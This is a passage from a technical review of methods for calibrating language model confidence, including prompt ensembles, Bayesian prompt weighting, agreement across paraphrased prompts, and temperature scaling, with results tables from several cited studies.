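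They also measured the share of items a system could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before more than 5% of its answers were wrong. The full procedure raised the average share from 8% to 37% on banking requests, but only from 12% to 19% on discussion posts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on discussion posts, the share fell from 30% to almost zero. ECE improved on both tasks, so it was a poor guide to how many answers someone could safely accept.

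Running all the rotations takes one query per option, but many questions need fewer. The researchers stopped querying once the gap between the two highest average log probabilities passed a threshold, which they chose using unlabelled inputs. On a routing question with 18 options, this rule took 7.3 rotations on average, gave the same answer as all 18 for 98.7% of inputs, and let the server handle 2.2 times as many decisions per second. When they chose the threshold on one set of inputs and checked it on another, the rule needed 10.6 rotations. Its guarantee covers only the answer, not the confidence.

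### Which correction to use

How much an ensemble helps depends partly on the single prompt it is compared with. Hua and colleagues found a lower ECE when they combined paraphrases with a temperature, but their baseline was the original wording of each question. Weng and colleagues compared their ensemble with the best of 15 prompts, chosen using thousands of labels, and on matched data the single prompt did better. Thirty labels may be enough to fit a temperature, but these experiments do not show that thirty are enough to pick the best prompt reliably.

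The table shows which method the evidence favours under different conditions. "Matched" means that the labelled examples come from the same source as the questions the model will face, and "shifted" means they do not. Most rows rest on a single set of experiments.

| Labels | Data | Queries per question | Favoured method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 1 | No good option | Batch calibration left log loss at 1.28 in tests by Weng and colleagues |
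| None | Any | 3 to 10 | Arithmetic mean over prompts | Three prompts gave 60% of the gain and ten gave all of it for Weng and colleagues |
| None | Long option lists | Up to one per option | Rotations, to improve the answer | Accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points in *AnyJev Technical Report*, but overconfidence remained |
| From similar tasks only | New task in a similar format | 1 | Predicted or borrowed temperature | ECE on MMLU was 0.078 or 0.119, against 0.196 for permutations, in *Thermometer* |
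| About 30 or more | Matched | 1 | Temperature fitted on those labels | It overtook the predicted temperature at about 30 labels in *Thermometer* |
| Enough for a temperature, with no choice of prompt | Matched | Several | Ensemble, then temperature | ECE was 0.039, against 0.090 for temperature alone, but accuracy fell by 2 points for Hua and colleagues |
| Enough for a temperature | Matched, long option lists | One per option | Rotations, then temperature | ECE fell below 0.10 in *AnyJev Technical Report* |
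| Thousands | Matched | 1 | One prompt, chosen together with its correction | Log loss was 0.546, against 0.566 for the calibrated ensemble, for Weng and colleagues |
| Thousands | Shifted | 1 | One calibrated prompt, with little benefit | Log loss was 0.680, against 0.685 for a constant forecast, for Weng and colleagues |
| Thousands | Shifted | 15 | Calibrated ensemble | Log loss was 0.651, against 0.680 for one calibrated prompt, for Weng and colleagues |

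## Learning how much to trust each prompt

An equal-weight average lets a bad template lower the result as much as a good one raises it. A developer with a few labelled examples can instead fit a weight for each prompt. The pooled probability of option k is then

$$\bar{p}_k = \sum_{r=1}^{R} w_r\,p_{r,k}, \qquad w_r \ge 0, \quad \sum_{r=1}^{R} w_r = 1$$

where w_r is the weight of prompt r. Setting every weight to 1/R gives the arithmetic mean, and giving one prompt a weight of 1 amounts to using that prompt alone.

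### Treating the prompt as unknown

*Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known way to fit these weights. The method starts with several prompts that have the same meaning and, before using any labels, treats each as equally likely to be the best one for the task. A prompt's probability of being the best rises if the model gives high probabilities to the correct answers under it, and the final value is the prompt's weight.

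Formally, the method looks for the weights with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, which is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives over the prompts once the labels are known. This is called variational inference. With n labelled questions, it means maximising

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} w_r \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{r,i} \;-\; \sum_{r=1}^{R} w_r \ln w_r$$

where p_{r,i} is the probability that prompt r gives to the correct answer to question i. The first term is the likelihood term, which is higher when more weight goes to prompts that did well on the labels. The second is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal.

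Without the entropy term, the best solution would put all the weight on the prompt with the highest likelihood, however narrow its lead. Entropy cannot exceed ln R, which for ten prompts is about 2.3, the log loss of a single wrong answer given with 0.90 confidence. Differences in likelihood tend to grow with every label, so the entropy term matters most when there are few labels or the prompts perform almost equally well.

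For a fixed list of prompts, the maximum has an exact formula:

$$w_r = \frac{e^{-n\ell_r}}{\sum_{s=1}^{R} e^{-n\ell_s}}$$

where ℓ_r is prompt r's average log loss on the labelled questions. If one prompt's log loss is 0.1 lower than another's, its weight is 2.7 times as large after ten labels and about 150 times as large after 50.

Tonolini and colleagues call the result a Bayesian input layer. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of fixed values, and averages its predictions over that distribution. Here the language model's parameters stay fixed, and the distribution is only over the instructions placed before the question. The method therefore works on closed models that return probabilities. *Textual Bayes* extends the idea by inferring the wording of the prompts from a small training set.

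*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes the variation across prompts as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than ambiguity in the question. This variation measures only the part of that uncertainty that depends on the prompt, so no weighting of the prompts can reveal a mistake that the model makes under all of them.

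Tonolini and colleagues tested the method on text classification, with and without solved examples in the prompt, and reported that it estimated uncertainty better than several baselines did.

### Three prompts, one of them poor

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions under prompts A, B and C, always with 0.90 confidence. On 20 labelled questions, it gets 16 right with A, 15 with B and 10 with C, which is no better than guessing. Each right answer multiplies a prompt's likelihood by 0.9 and each wrong one by 0.1, so a prompt with one more right answer than another gets nine times the weight. The Bayesian weights are about 0.90 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.000002 for C.

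The model then answers 200 new questions, and its accuracy under each prompt is the same as before. A and B are both right on 130 questions, A but not B on 30, B but not A on 20, and neither on 20. C is right on half of each group. The table compares five ways of using the prompts.

| Method | Weights of A, B, C | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 77.5 | 0.067 | 0.60 | 0.530 |
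| Bayesian weights | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 | 80.0 | 0.080 | 0.66 | 0.500 |
| Best weights in hindsight | 0.60, 0.36, 0.04 | 80.0 | 0.017 | 0.66 | 0.465 |
| A alone | 1, 0, 0 | 80.0 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.545 |
| A alone, T = 1.58 | 1, 0, 0 | 80.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

The Bayesian weights raise accuracy and lower log loss by removing the harm done by C. They also give B almost no weight, although B is useful. When B disagrees with A, A is right only 60% of the time, but the pooled confidence falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. As a result, A alone with a fitted temperature has almost the same log loss as the weighted pool, although it cannot rank its answers.

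The method undervalues B partly because it treats the model's stated confidence as accurate. Getting 16 answers right instead of 15 could easily be luck, but at 0.90 confidence the method gives A nine times B's weight. At 0.80 confidence, the ratio would be four. Overconfidence therefore concentrates the weights as well as distorting the probabilities. More labels would not help here, because with 40 labels and the same accuracies the ratio would be 81.

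The other reason is that the likelihood term scores each prompt separately, so it gives B no credit for being right where A is wrong. A developer could instead choose the weights that minimise the log loss of the pooled probability:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(\sum_{r=1}^{R} w_r\,p_{r,i}\right)$$

The table's hindsight weights come from applying this method to the 200 test questions themselves. With only 20 labels, the fitted weights would be less accurate and the gain smaller.

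### Weights that depend on the image

A prompt may suit some inputs better than others. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Slyman, Tanjim et al., 2025) extends the method to GPT-4o as a judge of generated images. The model receives two images made from the same caption and selects the better one, and the labels are human preferences. The prompts vary in their wording, their layout and the role they give the model, such as a photographer or a landscape artist.

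The method first uses CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, to sort a set of unlabelled images into K clusters. It then fits a set of prompt weights for each cluster. A new image x can belong partly to several clusters, with larger shares for those it most resembles, and the pooled probability of answer y is

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_{z=1}^{K} p(z\mid x) \sum_{r=1}^{R} w_{z,r}\,p_r(y\mid x)$$

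where p(z | x) is the image's share in cluster z and w_{z,r} is the weight of prompt r in that cluster.

The researchers compared this with a randomly chosen prompt, the prompt with the highest accuracy on the labelled pairs, the plain average, and the text-only Bayesian weights. They tested 5, 10 or 20 prompts with 5, 10, 20 or 50 labelled pairs, and repeated each test with many random draws of the labels. The table gives the results for 10 prompts and 20 labelled pairs, on 14,400 pairs from HPSv2, a dataset of human preferences between images.

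| Method | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompt | 0.260 | 0.271 | 1.002 | 66.7 | 0.780 |
| Best prompt | 0.127 | 0.152 | 0.618 | 81.2 | 0.897 |
| Plain average | 0.142 | 0.151 | 0.473 | 80.4 | 0.897 |
| Text-only Bayesian weights | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.547 | 81.0 | 0.897 |
| Image-dependent weights | 0.091 | 0.135 | 0.430 | 82.0 | 0.900 |

Image-dependent weights had the lowest ECE in all twelve combinations of prompts and labels. Slyman and colleagues checked the differences with permutation tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, and corrected for multiple tests. Both the 36% reduction in ECE relative to the plain average and the advantage over text-only weights were significant at the 95% level. The tests cover only one judge model and one dataset.

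Text-only weights had a lower ECE than the plain average but a higher log loss. The formula for the weights suggests that this happens because one prompt gets nearly all the weight. The best prompt's log loss was 0.38 lower than a random prompt's, and over 20 labels a gap of that size makes the better prompt's weight about 2,000 times the other's. The weighted ensemble then behaves much like a single prompt, including its highly confident errors. The ensemble's accuracy and AUROC were almost the same as the best prompt's.

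### Whether the clusters help

The gain from image-dependent weights may have little to do with images. In the objective that Slyman and colleagues print, the entropy term appears once for every labelled example, whereas in the text-only version it appears once in total. Maximising the printed objective gives

$$w_{z,r} \propto e^{-\ell_{z,r}}$$

where ℓ_{z,r} is prompt r's average log loss on the labelled pairs, each counted according to its share in cluster z. The number of labels no longer multiplies the loss, so the weights stay much closer to equal. In the three-prompt example, this rule with a single cluster would give weights of 0.41, 0.37 and 0.21 and a log loss of 0.493, slightly better than the text-only weights.

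Changing the number of clusters had almost no effect on ECE. With 10 prompts and 20 labels, ECE was 0.090 with four clusters and 0.091 with 64. The number of labels also mattered little. With 20 prompts, ECE was 0.080 with five labels and 0.076 with 50, even though five labels are far too few to learn separate preferences for many kinds of image. Both results suggest that most of the gain comes from mild weights that are similar across clusters.

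Other evidence suggests the opposite. Slyman and colleagues write that their method becomes the text-only one when there is a single cluster, which would be true only if the entropy term appeared once. In a run with 64 clusters and 200 labels, they also found that most meaningful clusters tended toward one prompt, often one with a fitting role, such as a landscape artist for drawings of fields. The paper does not include a run with one cluster and the same entropy term, which would show how much the clusters contribute.

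A second experiment tested the weights on pairs with no right answer. The researchers paired images of different people made from the same caption, so an unbiased judge should give each image a probability of 0.50. They fitted the weights on much easier pairs, in which one image was a deliberately damaged copy of the other. With 10 prompts and 20 labels, average confidence was 0.656 for equal weights, 0.705 for image-dependent weights, 0.715 for text-only weights and 0.831 for the best prompt. Slyman and colleagues think image-dependent weights best balance caution on this test with accuracy on HPSv2, but on this test alone, equal weights did better than weights learned from the easier pairs.

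### Using the labels on a single prompt

A developer whose labels are good enough to fit weights could instead use them to choose one prompt and calibrate it. Either approach starts with 200 queries if the developer runs 10 prompts on 20 labelled questions. After that, the ensemble takes ten queries per question instead of one. The developer can drop prompts whose weights are close to zero, but the more prompts this removes, the less the ensemble differs from a single prompt.

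Slyman and colleagues did not test a single prompt with a fitted temperature. The parameter called temperature in their method only controls how sharply images are divided among clusters. Weng and colleagues note that both weighting papers include a prompt selected on labelled data among their baselines, and say that they add a comparison with a prompt that is both selected and calibrated. They found that this single prompt beat a calibrated equal-weight average on matched data but usually lost to it on a second benchmark. They did not test fitted weights, so none of the three papers shows whether a weighted ensemble beats a calibrated single prompt.

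The ranking results from Slyman and colleagues give some idea of how that comparison might turn out. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of discrimination, for 10 prompts. Higher is better.

| Labels | Best prompt | Plain average | Text-only weights | Image-dependent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.818 | 0.844 | 0.835 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.842 | 0.844 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
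| 20 | 0.847 | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| 50 | 0.854 | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.845 |

With 50 labels, the best prompt ranked the pairs slightly better than any of the ensembles. Without any correction to its confidence, its ECE was 0.121, compared with 0.088 for image-dependent weights. Temperature scaling does not change the ranking when there are only two options, so a developer could use it to try to close the gap in ECE without losing the better ranking.

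The case for an ensemble is stronger with five labeled questions, because the prompt that scores best on them often does so by chance. A prompt with 81% accuracy has about a 35% chance of getting all five right, which would make its fitted temperature zero. Weighting the prompts can't cause this problem, because a weighted average of their predictions is never more extreme than the most extreme prediction.

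Weng and colleagues used 8,109 labels to choose and calibrate their prompts, so their results do not settle what happens in between. With about 20 or more labels from the deployment setting, a weighted ensemble should have to beat a calibrated single prompt, which takes a fraction of the compute to run. With only five or ten labels, mild weights or a plain average are safer.

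## Agreement across prompts when answers are free text or probabilities are hidden

Averaging probabilities over prompts requires a fixed list of options and a probability for each option under every prompt. Free-text answers have no such list, and some commercial services return only text, without the probabilities. In both cases, a developer can still send the model several versions of a question and measure agreement, which is the share of versions whose answers have the same meaning as the most common answer. This share can serve as the confidence in that answer.

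### Deciding which answers match

Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of Australia in ten different wordings. The model replies "Canberra" four times, "It is Canberra" twice, "Canberra, Australia" once, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. Seven of the ten replies mean Canberra, so agreement is 0.7. A program that compared the exact text would find only four matching replies and report 0.4. Token probabilities are also split among different wordings of the same answer, a problem that multiple-choice questions avoid by using answer letters.

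Researchers therefore group the answers by meaning, usually with a second model. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) puts two answers in the same group if a natural language inference model predicts that each implies the other. Grouping mistakes distort the confidence. Separating "Canberra" from "Canberra, Australia" makes agreement too low, and merging "Canberra" with "a city in Australia" can make it too high. Mathematics problems with numerical answers mostly avoid this difficulty.

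Some outputs need a looser definition of a match because exact agreement can make a model look far less reliable than it is. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* compared the first action that OpenVLA, a robot-control model, chose under an original instruction with its choices under 20 rephrasings. All six movement values matched exactly in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. But the average difference was 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the robot completed 76% to 88% of the tasks.

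### Rewording and resampling

A developer can also measure agreement by sending the same prompt repeatedly at a sampling temperature above zero, so that the answers can differ. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, lists this separately from rephrasing the prompt. Repeating one prompt measures the randomness in the model's answers to it, and rephrasing also measures how much the answers depend on the wording.

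Two versions of the Canberra example show the difference. In the first, the model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.7 under each of ten wordings. In the second, it always answers "Canberra" under seven of the wordings and never under the other three. Using all ten wordings gives an agreement of about 0.7 in both cases. Repeating one wording also gives about 0.7 in the first case, but in the second it gives 1.0 if the model always gives the same reply to that wording, even if the reply is "Sydney".

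Sampling each wording several times separates the two sources. If q_r is the share of replies under variant r that mean Canberra, and q̄ is the average of these shares, then

$$\bar{q}(1-\bar{q}) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} q_r(1-q_r) \;+\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(q_r-\bar{q})^2$$

The first term on the right is the variance due to randomness, and the second is the variance due to wording. The total is 0.21 in both versions of the example, but it comes entirely from randomness in the first version and entirely from wording in the second version.

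*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) compared paraphrasing a prompt with resampling the same prompt, using equal numbers of answers and mainly Claude 4.5 Haiku. Across six benchmarks, the answers disagreed on 27.4% of questions with paraphrasing and 22.8% with resampling. Both methods used a sampling temperature of 0.75, so the 27.4% includes disagreement from random sampling, and paraphrasing added 4.6 points.

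Adding typos to the prompts raised disagreement to 37.8%, but a majority vote over those prompts improved accuracy by only 1.2 points over a single answer, compared with 1.8 points for paraphrases. Kozodoi and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, but the result suggests that typos cause disagreement even on questions the model can answer reliably. Agreement would then underestimate confidence on those questions.

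### How coarse agreement is

With ten variants, agreement can take only ten values, from 0.1 to 1.0. On a yes/no question, the most common answer always has at least half the votes, which leaves six values. With five variants, only 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 are possible.

Agreement is also noisy, because the ten variants are a small sample of all the ways to ask the question. If 70% of all possible wordings lead to the same answer, the share among ten random ones has a standard deviation of 0.14. If 90% do, all ten will agree 35% of the time. A developer who sees unanimous agreement therefore cannot tell whether the model gives that answer for every wording or for only 90% of them.

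The error tends toward overconfidence because the developer always reports the share of the winning answer. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions at random, with either answer equally likely under any wording. Ten variants usually won't split five to five, and the winning answer's share averages 0.62. The model is right only half the time, so it would be overconfident by 0.12 on average.

Unanimous answers are the biggest problem for temperature scaling, because no temperature can lower their confidence of 1.0. A developer with labelled questions can instead replace each level of agreement with the accuracy of answers at that level. If unanimous answers are right 85% of the time, they get a confidence of 0.85. Without labels, using more prompt variants reduces the noise, but each variant requires another query.

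### The first experiments

*Strength in Numbers* (Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze, 2023) tested agreement across prompts on ten multiple-choice datasets with T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3. People wrote the first prompts, and a language model generated more so that the confidence could take finer values. Agreement gave better-calibrated confidence than the log probability of the answer to a single prompt. Fitting a temperature usually improves on that log probability too, so the result does not show whether agreement or temperature scaling is better.

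Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, tried a similar method on short free-text answers. They asked seven models about 12,500 facts, such as where a person died, and expanded each question into 30 prompts by replacing words with synonyms, translating the question into another language and back, and removing common words. They added up the probabilities of identical answers across the prompts, chose the answer with the highest total, and used its share of the total for all answers as its confidence. This method needs probabilities, but like agreement, it gives more confidence to answers that recur across prompts.

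Calibration improved in all four models with reported calibration results, mainly because fewer wrong answers had high confidence. Accuracy rose for three of the seven models and fell for the other four. Accuracy dropped sharply after adding just one paraphrase to the original prompt, and levelled off between 20 and 30 prompts.

Bad paraphrases seem to explain much of the lost accuracy. For "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", one synonym replacement produced "Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", and a translation through Japanese began "Where are the goodly places?" The 30 prompts led to 18 different answers. Seven prompts produced "Erlangen, Germany", and four produced the correct answer, "Heidelberg", which the original prompt also produced. Grouping answers by meaning would not have helped, since at least one other prompt led to "Erlangen", which would have added to the wrong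 answer's votes. But the wrong answer had only about a quarter of the votes, so the low agreement would have marked it as doubtful.

When Kamoda and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the paraphrases and removed one type of question that was especially hard to rephrase, accuracy also improved for T5-Large but still fell for T5-11B, the largest model in that test.

### Agreement against other measures of confidence

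Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, made a broader comparison, using 12 instruction-tuned open-weight models. They asked whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair of variables in six published causal graphs. Each question came in five prompt styles:

- the names of the variables only
- names and definitions
- a request to reason briefly before answering
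- five solved examples
- solved examples and a request to reason

The table compares agreement across these prompts with agreement across models of similar size, the probability of "Yes" or "No", and the model's stated percentage. The figures are averages over the six graphs. ECE here squares the gap in each bin, so an ECE of 0.04 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.2.

| Models | Confidence | ECE, squared gaps | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
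|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–14 billion parameters | Agreement across prompts | 0.038 | 0.176 | 0.661 | 75.5 |
| | Agreement across models | 0.019 | 0.149 | 0.692 | 79.2 |
| | Token probability | 0.226 | 0.354 | 0.611 | 54.9 |
| | Stated percentage | 0.229 | 0.364 | 0.358 | 70.9 |
| 31–72 billion parameters | Agreement across prompts | 0.016 | 0.127 | 0.772 | 82.0 |
| | Agreement across models | 0.024 | 0.139 | 0.704 | 82.2 |
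| | Token probability | 0.217 | 0.346 | 0.582 | 62.0 |
| | Stated percentage | 0.205 | 0.320 | 0.448 | 79.4 |

Agreement across prompts did better than token probabilities and stated percentages on every measure. Kumar and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, but their test could not have detected any. With six datasets, the test's smallest possible p-value is 0.031, which rises to 0.1875 after correction for six comparisons. This is the lowest value they report, so at least one difference must have gone the same way on all six datasets.

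Part of agreement's advantage comes from better answers. Agreement measures confidence in the majority answer, which was right 82% of the time in the larger models, while the answer with the higher token probability was right 62% of the time. Agreement has a smaller lead over a baseline that always gives the overall accuracy of the majority answers as its confidence. That baseline would have a Brier score of 0.148 for the larger models and 0.185 for the smaller ones, compared with 0.127 and 0.176 for agreement.

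The results also varied between models and graphs. Some prompts included definitions or examples that others lacked, so they were not paraphrases, and a model might change its answer because it had more information. Kumar and colleagues did not test different wordings within each style. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so some of the disagreement was random.

For the larger models, requiring at least four of the five prompts to support a causal link removed 44.7% of the proposed links and raised the share of correct links among the rest from 25% to 33%. Kumar and colleagues also tried different temperatures on the saved "Yes" and "No" logits of two models, Gemma and Qwen. Higher temperatures improved Gemma's calibration but made less difference to Qwen's, and AUROC hardly changed for either. The researchers did not compare prompt agreement against temperature scaling fitted on labels.

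### Confidence that ignores the answer

An experiment by Xia and colleagues helps explain why agreement across prompts can provide information that a single confidence score doesn't. They tested ten measures of confidence, including token probabilities and stated percentages, on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They kept each question the same but worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".

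Confidence barely changed as long as the answer kept its meaning. On two of the datasets, SciQ and PopQA, the average standard deviation of confidence across the ten instructions was between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the measure. Averaging these scores over similar rewordings would therefore change little unless the answer changed.

But confidence also changed little when the meaning of the answer changed. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much confidence differed between answers with different meanings, and between equivalent answers. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage, the difference was larger for answers with different meanings, but only by 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. This gap reached 0.25 for the most responsive measure on PopQA, the probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer. At most one of two contradictory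 answers can be right, so a model that gives both the same high confidence is overconfident in at least one.

Agreement does respond to such changes, because a minority answer has fewer votes. Xia and colleagues did not test agreement, since their method already relies on comparing several answers. They point out that agreement has a similar weakness, because it gives the same confidence to two different answers with the same number of votes.

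### Averaging confidence without comparing answers

The robot-control experiment mentioned earlier measured confidence from token probabilities rather than agreement. The robot followed the original instruction, and the researchers used the 20 rephrasings only to estimate its chance of success. For each rephrasing, they averaged the probabilities of the action tokens the model chose, then averaged the results over all 20. Each of these results reflected the model's confidence in the action it chose for that rephrasing, so disagreement between actions could not by itself lower the estimate.

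The table gives results before the robot's first movement, from 500 simulated trials per row. Spatial, Object and Goal are sets of tasks. The last column is the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the robot's success rate.

| Model and tasks | ECE, original | ECE, 20 rephrasings | Brier, original | Brier, 20 rephrasings | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
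| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

Rephrasing lowered OpenVLA's ECE by 24% to 40% but made little difference to the other models. In five of the six rows, the Brier score was still worse than that of the constant forecast, so the averaged confidence predicted poorly which trials would succeed. UniVLA succeeded in 97% of its trials, so most of its calibration error must have been underconfidence, which averaging over prompts is not designed to correct.

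In tests with 1, 5, 10 and 20 rephrasings, OpenVLA's calibration error generally fell as the number rose. Platt scaling with separate parameters for each part of the robot's movement was tested in a different experiment, so the results do not show which correction works better.

### Adding stated confidence to the vote

When a service hides its probabilities, a developer can still ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. These percentages tend to be too high, partly because of the ownership bias described earlier. On mathematics problems, *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) combines them with the agreement between answers to five prompts, which encourage attitudes ranging from very cautious to very confident. The model gives an answer and a stated confidence for each prompt.

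The method first uses labelled problems to correct each stated confidence for the attitude of its prompt. Let q_r be the corrected confidence from prompt r, w_r a fitted weight for that prompt, and m the number of different answers. The evidence for answer a is then

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\eta}{m+1} + \sum_{r:\,a_r=a} w_r\,q_r$$

where a_r is the answer from prompt r and η is a small fitted constant. The method also allows for the possibility that every answer is wrong, for which the evidence is

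$$\alpha(\varnothing) = \frac{\eta}{m+1} + \beta_0 + \gamma\sum_{r} w_r\,(1-q_r)$$

with two more fitted constants, β₀ and γ. An answer's score is its evidence divided by the total.

Suppose three prompts lead to the answer 42, with corrected confidences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and two lead to 48, with 0.5 and 0.4. With all weights and γ equal to 1, η = 0.3 and β₀ = 0, the evidence is 2.2 for 42, 1.0 for 48 and 2.1 for neither. The score for 42 is therefore 2.2/5.3 ≈ 0.42, although 60% of the prompts gave that answer. Platt scaling then turns this score into a probability that the answer is right.

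The table averages the results over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of arithmetic problems. The method in the fourth row counts votes instead of using the stated percentages, but keeps the fitted prompt weights and the final Platt scaling.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, one prompt | 0.373 | 0.372 | 0.597 | 59.9 |
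| Agreement, five samples of one prompt | 0.130 | 0.153 | 0.778 | 66.7 |
| Mean stated confidence, five prompts | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.817 | 67.1 |
| Votes from five prompts, calibrated | 0.038 | 0.123 | 0.817 | 66.5 |
| DirEAG | 0.039 | 0.121 | 0.827 | 66.9 |

Counting votes did almost as well as the full method and had a lower ECE in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The stated percentages therefore added little once the votes were calibrated. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the final Platt scaling, since DirEAG's average ECE without it was 0.241. Xu and colleagues did not apply Platt scaling to the mean stated confidence or to the repeated samples, so part of the gap in ECE between those methods and the last two rows comes from the labels used to fit the scaling.

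AUROC allows a fairer comparison between different prompts and repeated samples, because Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores. Votes from five prompts had a higher AUROC than five samples of one prompt in eight of the nine combinations. This suggests that varying the prompt gives a more informative vote, although these prompts changed the model's attitude as well as the wording, and the vote used fitted weights.

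### One temperature for free-text answers

Temperature scaling works on free text too, but it affects the answers as well as the confidence. The developer divides the logits by the same temperature for every token the model generates. This changes which answers the model samples, and therefore how many fall into each group.

Lamb and colleagues tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fitted one temperature on questions with reference answers, sampled ten answers to each test question and grouped them by meaning. They compared the result with fixed temperatures of 1.0 and 0.5, the per-token temperatures of Xie and colleagues, and a form of Platt scaling with a separate factor and constant for every token in the vocabulary.

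The table shows how well the entropy of the groups separated right answers from wrong ones for Qwen 2.5 7B. Each group's probability is its share of the ten answers, so low entropy means that most answers agree.

| Correction | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions | AUROC, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1.0 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.569 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.749 | 0.666 |
| Platt scaling for each vocabulary token | 0.839 | 0.746 | 0.665 |
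| Separate temperature at each position | 0.843 | 0.759 | 0.579 |
| One fitted temperature | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.780 |

One fitted temperature did best on all three datasets. Changing the temperature can raise AUROC on free-text questions, unlike on yes/no questions, because each temperature produces a different set of answers. The fitted temperature also improved calibration on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the models answer from memory. On SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, the models were already well calibrated, and the temperature mainly improved AUROC.

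Per-token temperatures beat a single temperature on multiple-choice questions. Lamb and colleagues suggest that they do worse on free text because it contains many filler words. A method that adjusts each token separately can lower its training loss by fitting those words, which have little to do with whether the answer is right.

All ten answers came from the same prompt, so this experiment does not compare temperature scaling with rewording. Cox and colleagues came closer in an earlier test, which compared paraphrasing with a higher sampling temperature. However, they did not fit the temperature on labelled answers, and the best value may be lower than the default.

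Fitting a temperature in this way also requires token probabilities. If a service hides them but lets the developer set the sampling temperature, the developer can try several settings on labelled questions and keep the one where agreement best matches accuracy. Each setting requires a new set of answers.
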